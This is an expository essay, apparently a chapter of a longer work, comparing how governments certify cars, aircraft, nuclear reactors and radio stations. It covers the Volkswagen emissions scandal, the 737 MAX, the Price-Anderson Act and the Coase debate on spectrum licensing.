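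The law professor Cary Coglianese argues that the data do not show the slowdown in rules and surge in recalls that Mashaw and Harfst claim. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Mashaw and Harfst accept that NHTSA began issuing more rules again around 2000, but say that most of these required equipment that companies were already fitting, such as electronic stability control. A simple count would give these rules the same weight as rules that forced the industry to invent something.

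### How European type approval works

Europe's system began as trade policy. Countries had different technical requirements, so a company might have to alter and retest a car for each market. A 1970 European Economic Community directive set up a common procedure that would make approval in one member country valid in the others. Governments phased it in over decades, and it became compulsory for new types of passenger car in the 1990s. The United States already had a single national market when it regulated car safety, so it had no such reason to create a shared certificate.

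A company first chooses a national approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A testing organisation designated by the authority, called a technical service, then carries out or witnesses tests of sample vehicles, covering the brakes, lights, crash protection, exhaust and many other features. The authority also checks that the factory can build cars that match the samples. If everything meets the written requirements, the authority approves the type, and the company issues a certificate of conformity with each car it builds. Other EU countries must then accept the car without testing it again. If the type fails, the company may not sell it, as EUbusiness explains.

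The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents American carmakers, calls the European system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but-verify". It argues that carmakers leave a wide safety margin in the United States because the government can test any car on any dealer's lot. The council has an interest in persuading other countries to accept American cars, but its point about sampling is good, because a European carmaker knew when its test would take place and which vehicle the inspectors would examine.

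Type approval is still much less demanding than drug approval, because a carmaker only has to satisfy a list of written requirements. America and Europe chose different methods largely because of history, but neither requires drug-style approval for cars, which suggests that features of the car mattered too. Engineers understand most of a car's hazards well enough to write tests for them.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

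In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming almost half a million American diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the cheating by using on-board equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

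American carmakers certify crash safety themselves, but they need a certificate from the EPA before they can sell a car that emits pollutants. Volkswagen had obtained those certificates as well, so the scandal does not show that self-certification would have worked where type approval failed. It showed that a predictable test is easy to game, whether an American or a European authority gives it.

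One country can also put the same car under two regimes. In the United States, the maker certifies the brakes and the EPA certifies the exhaust. Shavell's theory offers a plausible reason. Someone whose brakes fail can identify the car and sue, but someone with asthma cannot trace the illness to the diesels that drove past. Buyers also have some reason to pay for good brakes and almost none to pay for cleaner air for strangers.

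The European Union responded with a stricter regulation, which took effect in September 2020. DieselNet's *EU reaches agreement to strengthen vehicle type approval system* notes that the old rules mainly covered checks before sale. Member countries must now also test at least one vehicle already on the road for every 40,000 new registrations, and a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. A country that registers two million new vehicles a year must therefore test 50, including ten for emissions. The sample is small, but one test can expose a fault in an entire model.

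The European Commission can now test vehicles itself, review the work of national authorities and suspend or withdraw approvals, according to the European Court of Auditors. It can also fine a company up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules (Council of the EU, *Approval and market surveillance for cars*). A new laboratory test has replaced the old one, and companies must also measure emissions on the road.

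The reform left one conflict of interest in place, because carmakers still pay the technical services that test their vehicles. The Commission proposed ending direct payment, but governments and the European Parliament did not keep that proposal. A technical service known for strictness can lose customers to a more lenient one. The new audits may discourage leniency, but they do not remove the incentive for it. By checking cars already in use, Europe has in effect added part of the American system to its own.

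### Whether either system makes cars safer

Americans die on the roads at more than twice the European Union's rate per head. This difference proves little about certification, because Americans also drive further, often in larger vehicles, and face different speed limits and drink-driving rules. A fair comparison requires data on what happens to people in similar crashes.

*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2018), part of a project that carmakers commissioned, used detailed crash records to estimate how cars built to American and European rules would perform in the same mix of accidents. For American front and side crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury or death was 3.5% in American-regulated cars and 2.3% in European-regulated ones. In rollovers, the estimated risk was lower in the American cars, at 7.1% compared with 12.8%. The estimates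 are uncertain, but they do not favour either system overall.

Even a clear result would not show which method of certification is better, because the standards also differ. Since the 2000s, Europe has required car fronts to be less harmful to pedestrians, while NHTSA did not propose a comparable standard until 2024. Having such a rule probably matters more to pedestrians than whether a company or an official certifies that a car meets it.

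A more basic objection is that car safety standards might not save lives at all. Sam Peltzman, who had estimated the cost of the 1962 drug law, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that people drive more dangerously when their cars protect them better. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman used trends from before regulation to predict deaths without the law, and found that the actual number was no lower. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

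This is hard to accept because the effect would have to be so large. If safety devices would cut deaths from 120 to 100 with no change in driving, drivers would have to cause 20% more equally serious crashes to cancel the benefit. Some people may speed up a little because they feel safer, but few drivers know how much protection a redesigned steering column gives them.

Later studies mostly found that drivers responded less than Peltzman had claimed. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States*, compared regulated cars with older ones and estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, found some sign of riskier driving but a substantial net saving of lives. Cohen and Einav (2003) found no significant evidence that laws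 requiring seat belt use made people drive more dangerously. The evidence does not support Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled the whole benefit, though his argument is a useful warning against relying on laboratory estimates alone.

Mashaw and Harfst note that death rates have fallen greatly since 1966, but that NHTSA's own research suggests much of the fall would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology. A rule that requires what most companies already do may have little effect of its own, though it can bring a safety feature to cheaper models sooner than the market would.

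### Driverless cars and the return of the permit

California never approved the design of an ordinary car's steering or brakes, but it requires a series of permits for a driverless car. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the vehicle to the public. It also needs permission from a separate state commission before it can charge passengers.

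These permits let officials halt a company's driverless cars without first proving a defect or writing a new standard, a power that NHTSA lacks. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. GM stopped funding the taxi business the next year.

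Other states require less. Texas let companies operate without a special permit until it passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation. That authorisation relies largely on companies' own statements that their vehicles meet the conditions, so the system is closer to self-certification than to California's staged review.

Britain chose national authorisation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally. The safety principles required by the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences when the system is in control. The vehicle also needs ordinary type approval. The government plans to bring the full system into force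 in 2027.

The American federal government still relies on self-certification, which works badly when the standards assume a human driver. Zoox, which Amazon owns, declared in 2022 that its taxi complied, although it had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA investigated the claim and in August 2025 gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads. A company that puts its driving software into a conventional car can avoid this difficulty because the car still has the controls the standards require, and no federal official has to approve the software.

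In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would accept closer federal oversight in return for an easier route to exemptions. Later that year the agency began work on rewriting standards for vehicles without manual controls. A House bill of 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require companies to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It would also raise the number of exempt vehicles a company can sell each year from 2,500 to 90,000. Under these proposals companies would provide more evidence about safety, but they would not need drug-style approval.

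Huber would expect lawmakers to require permits for a new kind of car. When California wrote its first rules, few people owned or worked on driverless cars, so there were few voters to object. Lawmakers could also restrict a few test vehicles without interrupting sales of millions of ordinary cars. But newness cannot fully explain the permits, since electric cars were also new to most buyers and needed no comparable permit.

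The older division of responsibility for drivers and vehicles probably matters more. American states have licensed drivers for about a century, while the federal government has set safety standards for cars since the 1960s. When software replaces the driver, nobody in the car needs to have passed a driving test, so a permit takes the place of the driver's license. This helps explain why California gave the job of issuing permits to its Department of Motor Vehicles, which also licenses human drivers.

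Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake, but Tesla could sell it without a driverless permit because the human remains legally responsible for driving. Disputes over its safety have gone to juries instead. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot looked down for a dropped phone and his car killed one person and badly injured another. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243m, including $200m in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, more than six years after the crash.

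## Aircraft and nuclear power: licensing that the industry wanted

American carmakers resisted federal safety rules until Congress was about to pass them. The aircraft industry had asked for such rules forty years earlier, when it had few passengers and trouble getting insurance. Nuclear companies accepted licensing as a condition of entering the business, but would not build reactors on a large scale until Congress limited what they would owe after an accident.

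### Flying without a licence

In the early 1920s any American could buy an aeroplane and sell rides in it. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, an industry body, counted 1,200 civilian aircraft in 1922. TIME reported that established companies flew half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. The rest belonged to "gypsy" pilots, young men who bought old government planes for a few hundred dollars and found passengers where they could. They had 122 accidents, which injured 100 people. The chamber had an interest in making cheap competitors look dangerous, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Passengers could not tell a good pilot from a bad one, so a gypsy pilot's crash could discourage them from flying with anyone.

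Insurers tried to solve the problem first. They could not trust pilots, who exaggerated their flying hours and left out their accidents. From July 1921, the members of an insurers' association would cover an aircraft against fire, theft or collision only if Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a private testing company, had registered it. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, a pilot needed a medical examination and two references, and an aircraft had to pass a yearly inspection and a test flight to earn an airworthiness certificate. In four years, UL registered only 47 pilots and 44 aircraft, and certified only 11 aircraft as airworthy.

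Private certification affected only people who wanted insurance. An itinerant pilot with a cheap plane could fly without it, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had no power to ground him. The scheme also did little for injured passengers, since it covered damage to the aircraft. According to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the early airlines had no liability insurance.

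Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government." Downs considers this not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted one another and their lobbyists often disagreed. Industry support for regulation grew in 1925, when Congress opened airmail routes to private contractors and big investors moved in. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, recounts that commercial interests pressed the government for safety standards, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

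Companies had been asking for civil licences since well before the military disaster that played a part in the Act. After a Navy airship crashed in a storm in 1925, General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect. Coolidge appointed a board to take the initiative away from Mitchell's allies, and the board's report shaped the Act.

Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors fits part of this history. The established firms stood to gain if inspectors grounded the itinerant "gypsy" flyers. However, the Act gave these firms no lasting exemption for their existing aircraft. Under the first regulations, owners of aircraft in interstate commerce had to apply for a licence by May 1927, and could operate as before only until July while awaiting a decision. Exempting old planes would have defeated the purpose of licensing, because they were the ones frightening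 the public. There were also few owners to complain, because the country had so few aircraft.

Airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. This fits Carpenter's argument that approval can increase sales. But better aircraft, airmail income and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic also helped, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the licences.

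The Act made one department responsible for both promoting and regulating aviation. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, recounts that the new regulator, the Aeronautics Branch, at first kept its accident findings secret. Press and political pressure grew from late 1928, and the Branch changed its policy after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Secrecy may have protected the industry's reputation for a while, but it kept other operators from learning what had gone wrong.

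### How an aircraft gets its certificates

The Branch approved its first design, a three-seat biplane called the Buhl Airster, in March 1927, eight weeks after the company applied. The company had to submit drawings and a calculation of the stresses on the structure, and then pass an inspection and flight tests. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* explains that a maker could skip design approval, but then every plane it built had to go through the same analysis and tests. Type approval therefore saved money for companies building many identical planes.

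The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the modern procedure, which starts with an agreement about the rules. The maker describes its design, and the FAA establishes a "certification basis", the exact requirements the aircraft must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the agency can write special conditions for it. The agency can also grant exemptions, or accept a different design that is equally safe.

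The maker then proposes a test, calculation, inspection or simulation to show that the design meets each requirement, and the FAA decides whether that method is sound. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, and pilots fly the prototypes. If the FAA finds that the design satisfies the whole certification basis, it issues the type certificate.

After the design is certified, the company receives a production certificate once it has shown that its factory can keep building the same aircraft. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it enters service, to guard against faults in that particular aircraft.

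The special conditions make this system stricter than the type approval of cars, because the agency can add requirements for a single design. This flexibility is one reason *Certified Safe* used aircraft certification as the model for its AI scheme. But special conditions only help if somebody foresees the danger. The FAA wrote them for the lithium batteries in Boeing's 787, but in January 2013 two of those batteries overheated within ten days of each other. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for more than three months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a metal box. American accident investigators later concluded that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had failed to notice.

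### Letting the maker check its own work

The government has never employed enough people to check every part of every aircraft. In 1926 it relied on private doctors to examine pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* traces the present system of delegation to a 2003 law. Under the programme the FAA created in 2005, a unit of employees at a company such as Boeing can do certification work on the agency's behalf.

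Delegation makes sense under Shavell's theory, because the company usually knows more about its aircraft than the regulator does. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because the people checking Boeing's work for the government depend on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

The 737 MAX tested this arrangement. It was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air.

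An example with invented numbers shows why using one sensor was dangerous. If a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, software that relies on that sensor alone will misfire about that often. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, it will misfire only when both fail on the same flight, or about one flight in ten billion.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the system. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times until it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide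 for 20 months.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy, and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. They also noted how small an earlier penalty had been. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12m to settle 13 enforcement cases, most of them about violations in a period when it made more than $80bn in gross profit.

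The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not give its staff enough independence. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee of relentless pressure to meet schedules and of managers ignoring specialist engineers.

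Experts disagree about whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. A special committee set up by the Transportation Secretary asked people across the industry and reported that every expert said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern systems for alerting the crew. The engineer is probably right that the old certificate let Boeing avoid some useful equipment. But a fuller review would still have depended on what Boeing disclosed. In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

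### What changed after the crashes

Just weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes how the crashes shifted Congress's attention from streamlining certification to strengthening oversight. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but made companies disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over who serves in their delegated units. In 2022 the FAA required companies to investigate and report any interference with employees doing the agency's work.

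The FAA now does more of the difficult work itself. When it approved the MAX 7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX, on 3 August 2026, the agency said it had performed or directly reviewed the significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and human factors (FAA, 2026). That review took almost a decade. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest version that October. Boeing once expected to deliver it in 2023 and now expects to start in 2027, with 1,555 on order.

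Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, which the FAA took away in 2019 after the crashes. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, and inspectors compared the results. They found that production quality was much the same whoever issued the certificates, so on 20 July 2026 the FAA gave the task back to Boeing for all its MAX and 787 aircraft.

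Alternating weeks was a sensible test of routine checks at the end of the production line. It showed less about whether Boeing's staff would challenge a flawed design. Their earlier failure to do so had killed 346 people. The OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open. One is to update the rule on how much of an old aircraft design the FAA must reconsider when the manufacturer changes it.

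### Reactors: from state monopoly to licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved reactors and their fuel for the government, mainly to keep bomb-making technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. A company needed a permit to start construction and then a licence to operate the plant. Companies welcomed licensing because it loosened the earlier law and let them enter the industry.

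Like the early aviation regulator, the Commission had to both promote and regulate the industry. Congress separated the two roles in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to handle safety and moving promotion elsewhere.

Even a licensed reactor was hard to insure against disaster. Insurers deal best with many small, separate losses. If one house in a thousand burns down each year, a company insuring a million houses can expect roughly a thousand fires and set its premiums accordingly. A serious reactor accident would be rare, but the loss could be enormous. In March 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and do $7bn of damage to property. If such an accident had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a fair premium for the property damage would be $700,000 a year, but an insurer would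 need 10,000 years of premiums from that reactor to cover one loss.

Nobody knew the probability of a serious accident, because there was almost no experience of running commercial reactors. The insurers pooled their resources and offered $60m of cover per plant, more than they had ever committed to a single risk. Manufacturers and electricity companies told Congress that they would leave the nuclear business if it did not limit their liability for damage above that amount.

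### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress agreed to limit liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60m, and the government would pay up to another $500m. Nobody would owe anything beyond that $560m. If an accident had caused $7bn of property damage, victims could have counted on eight cents for each dollar they lost.

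Over time Congress replaced the government's money with the industry's. Operators must now buy $500m of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25m a year. With around 95 reactors taking part, and a small surcharge for legal costs, the total comes to a little over $16bn. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In 2024 it extended the system for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

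The law also makes claims easier to win. In a serious accident, companies must give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims do not need to prove negligence. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers began within days to pay the living expenses of families who had left the area. They eventually spent about $71m on claims and legal costs, which was below the cap.

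Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any harm above it. The cap's value to reactor owners depends on how likely such harm is. If an accident did $100bn of damage, $84bn would be uncovered. At a yearly chance of one in a million, the cap would save each reactor's owner $84,000 a year in expected damages. At one in 10,000, it would save $8.4m, or about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour from a large reactor. The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at roughly $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity. But its estimate also relied on probabilities that nobody can check against a long record of disasters.

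Defenders of the cap reply that abolishing it would not create the missing $84bn, because an electricity company that owed $100bn could not pay. The shared fund is larger than most single owners could provide. The Supreme Court found this argument persuasive when it upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

This reply defends the shared fund better than it defends the cap. Congress could have kept the fund and also let victims claim the responsible company's other assets, as Japan does. The companies' warning in 1957 suggests that they expected to lose something if their liability were unlimited. Even with the cap, an operator has a reason to avoid accidents, because it would still lose the plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1bn, many times what the victims received.

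### Did licensing stop reactors?

Supporters of nuclear power often blame licensing for how few reactors the United States has built since the 1970s. The two-step licence exposed companies to the unusual risk of spending billions on a plant and then being unable to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5bn and never sold electricity commercially, largely because local and state officials would not cooperate on an evacuation plan. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required changes to plants that were already half built, when altering a design is very expensive.

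If licensing did keep reactors off the market, more people probably died as a result, though they are as hard to identify as the patients who die waiting for a drug. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. Those plants generated about 1,850 billion kilowatt-hours that year, so the estimate implies about seven deaths per billion. A large reactor producing eight billion kilowatt-hours a year in place of coal would have prevented nearly 60 of those deaths each year.

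The timing counts against licensing as the main cause. American companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had forecast, and high interest rates made projects that took a decade to finish more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes most of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Some of that work would have gone into satisfying regulators, so the result does not rule out NRC requirements as a cause, but it suggests that poor project management mattered too.

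Licensing was probably a serious burden on nuclear power, but removing it would not have made reactors cheap. The NRC later introduced a combined licence so that a company could get permission to build and operate a reactor at the same time. Georgia Power and its partners received combined licences for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2012, but the reactors started commercial service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35bn, more than double the original estimate. The builders had started with an unfinished design, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

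Both parties nevertheless consider the NRC too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. A companion order created a way for companies to build test reactors under the Department of Energy's authority, without an NRC licence.

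The NRC can move faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower, a company Bill Gates founded, plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. If the NRC misses a deadline, the reactor is not approved by default, unlike a drug under the 1938 law. But there is evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems, which is a reason to watch reactor decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline.

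### When one company's accident hurts the rest

Parson groups aviation and nuclear power together as complex systems that rarely fail but can fail terribly. Engineers cannot predict every way such a system might break down, so they add layers of protection. Strict control is practical because there are few nuclear plants and thousands of aircraft share a small number of designs. An official who spends a year examining one airliner design protects everyone who will fly in the hundreds of aircraft built to it. The same effort spent on one new industrial chemical would usually protect far fewer people.

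Parson adds that hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle, because everyone can see how bad the worst accident would be. This helps to explain why Congress required licences in both industries without waiting for a civilian catastrophe. A plane crash, unlike most car crashes, kills many people at once and makes the news.

The companies also had a commercial reason to want their rivals supervised, because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months, although none of them had failed. Under Price-Anderson, the owner of ten American reactors could owe nearly $1.6bn for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, the electricity companies set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants, in addition to the government's inspections.

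Carmakers have much less reason to care about a competitor's crashes. Few people give up driving because another company's brakes failed, and some switch to a safer brand. Aviation has become somewhat more like this since the 1920s. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, people kept flying, and Boeing's main rival, Airbus, overtook it as the largest maker of airliners. An industry is therefore most likely to ask for licensing while it is young and customers cannot yet tell its careful firms from its reckless ones.

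## Broadcasting: licences to share out frequencies

Licences for aircraft and reactors exist mainly to prevent accidents. Radio broadcasts don't pose that kind of danger, but an American station still needs a federal licence because two nearby stations on the same frequency drown each other out. An agency can approve two good sleeping pills, but when two stations in one town want the same frequency, someone has to choose between them.

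### From distress calls to broadcasting

Radio licensing began at sea, where it did concern safety. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, a nearby ship missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. A law passed that July, reprinted in *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931), required "a constant wireless watch" on passenger ships. The Radio Act of August 1912 then made it a crime to send radio signals across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.* (1943), attributed this act to a radio treaty that the United States had just ratified.

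Congress had ships and telegraph messages in mind. But in November 1920 a Pittsburgh station broadcast the results of the presidential election. Most historians consider this the first commercial broadcast, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. By 1923 there were several hundred stations. Herbert Hoover, the Commerce Secretary, at first put them all on two frequencies. He later opened 96 channels, but by November 1925 almost 600 stations had filled every channel and another 175 had applied, so Hoover made many stations share a channel by broadcasting at different times.

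The courts then ruled that he had no power to do this. *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (Van Orsdel, 1923) concerned a New York telegraph company whose licence Hoover had refused to renew. The court held that the Secretary had to license any applicant who met the terms of the 1912 Act, even if the station would interfere with others.

The second case concerned Zenith's station near Chicago. Its licence covered only two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson (1926) found for Zenith because Congress had not authorised the Secretary to add restrictions of his own. Wilkerson also asked what rule Congress had laid down for dividing the hours between Zenith and General Electric, if the Act did give the Secretary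 that power.

In July 1926 the acting Attorney General agreed that Hoover could not control stations' frequencies, power or hours. Hoover gave up the next day and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), the agency that then had to deal with the problem, called the situation "almost hopelessly involved".

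Meanwhile, an Illinois court tried another solution. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had been using a wavelength of 302.8 metres for about a year when a rival station moved to a nearby wavelength. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on the station, and had listeners who knew where to find it. The court ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) away from WGN's frequency. The 96 channels were ten kilocycles apart. *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle*, in the magazine Radio Broadcast, reported that WGN had legally established its priority. The judge treated a frequency much as the law treats land that a settler has claimed and farmed.

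Congress rejected this approach within weeks. In December 1926 it passed a resolution denying that anyone could own a frequency, and in February 1927 it passed the Radio Act. The Act set up the Federal Radio Commission, which could issue licences for up to three years if that would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept this test and replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

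The test makes a broadcasting licence very different from drug approval. A drug company has to show that its product meets a standard, whether or not a rival also applies. The FCC may have to choose between two competent applicants, so it has to judge which would serve listeners better.

### Whether radio needed a licensing agency

The official account is that Congress had to regulate radio because frequencies were scarce. In the 1943 case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the radio spectrum "simply is not large enough to accommodate everybody". He compared regulating radio to controlling traffic, but said that Congress had also made the FCC responsible for "the composition of that traffic". His example was a town with room for only two stations. If one man obtained both licences and broadcast the same programme on each, the stations would not interfere with each other, but one frequency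 would be wasted.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. Almost everything people use is scarce, he pointed out, and the government does not usually hand it out. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, but no federal commission chooses between the two uses. Whoever values the land most can buy or rent it from its owner. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes his list of possible users of a frequency, which included the police, a taxi service and a film company keeping in touch with its stars. Coase thought prices would be especially useful for choosing among such different users.

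Suppose a new station would earn its owner $30,000 a year but would cost an existing station $50,000 a year through interference. If the existing station owns the frequency, the newcomer can't afford to buy its consent. If the newcomer owns it, the existing station could pay the newcomer $40,000 a year to stay off the air, and both would be better off. The newcomer stays off the air either way, and ownership only determines whether the existing station has to pay. This result, now called the Coase theorem, holds only if the two sides can bargain easily. It also measures a station's value by its profits, which may not reflect what listeners would lose.

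Coase had few allies at first. When he presented the idea to the FCC in 1959, the first question was whether it was a joke, according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

Coase's economic argument has held up better than his account of the history. He believed that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that Congress understood it well and chose licensing out of self-interest. The Oak Leaves decision, which was printed in the *Congressional Record*, had just shown that courts could protect frequencies as property. Licensing protected established broadcasters from newcomers who would otherwise have claimed unused frequencies, and in return politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium. Hazlett also suspected that Hoover had let the chaos develop to force Congress to act,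 since Hoover neither appealed against the Zenith ruling nor tried to organise voluntary cooperation.

This resembles Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors, except that the politicians also want something for themselves. In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) accept that Hazlett disproved Coase's version of events, but they doubt Hazlett's account of the motives. If politicians simply wanted power over profitable businesses, they could have licensed every industry in this way. Moss and Fein argue that lawmakers saw radio as a political danger. In the debates of the 1920s, members of Congress repeatedly worried that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked what would stop one company from buying every station in Chicago if a licence could be sold along with the equipment.

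His worry had some basis. If each Chicago station had won the 50 kilocycles of clearance that WGN won, the broadcast band would have had room for about 20 of them at a time, but the area had more than 40. Under a property system, many owners would have had to share hours or sell out, and the richest companies could have bought the most.

Moss and Fein rely heavily on speeches, but a politician who wanted a hold over broadcasters would have been unlikely to say so publicly. The ban on foreign owners is better evidence. Congress refused licences to any company in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock. This left fewer potential buyers for stations, so it did not help established broadcasters who might want to sell.

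Licensing did not prevent concentration in broadcasting. The Federal Judicial Center reports that by the end of 1938, stations owned by or affiliated with the national networks used 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power. When one network bought the rights to the 1939 World Series, many listeners could not hear it because their local stations had exclusive contracts with other networks. The FCC restricted such contracts in its 1941 rules, which the Supreme Court upheld in Frankfurter's opinion.

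Interference explains why radio needed some kind of exclusive rights, but not why broadcasters had to keep returning to a commission that could judge their service. Hazlett's explanation for this and Moss and Fein's are both plausible, and the same politician could easily have feared a radio monopoly and wanted influence over the stations.

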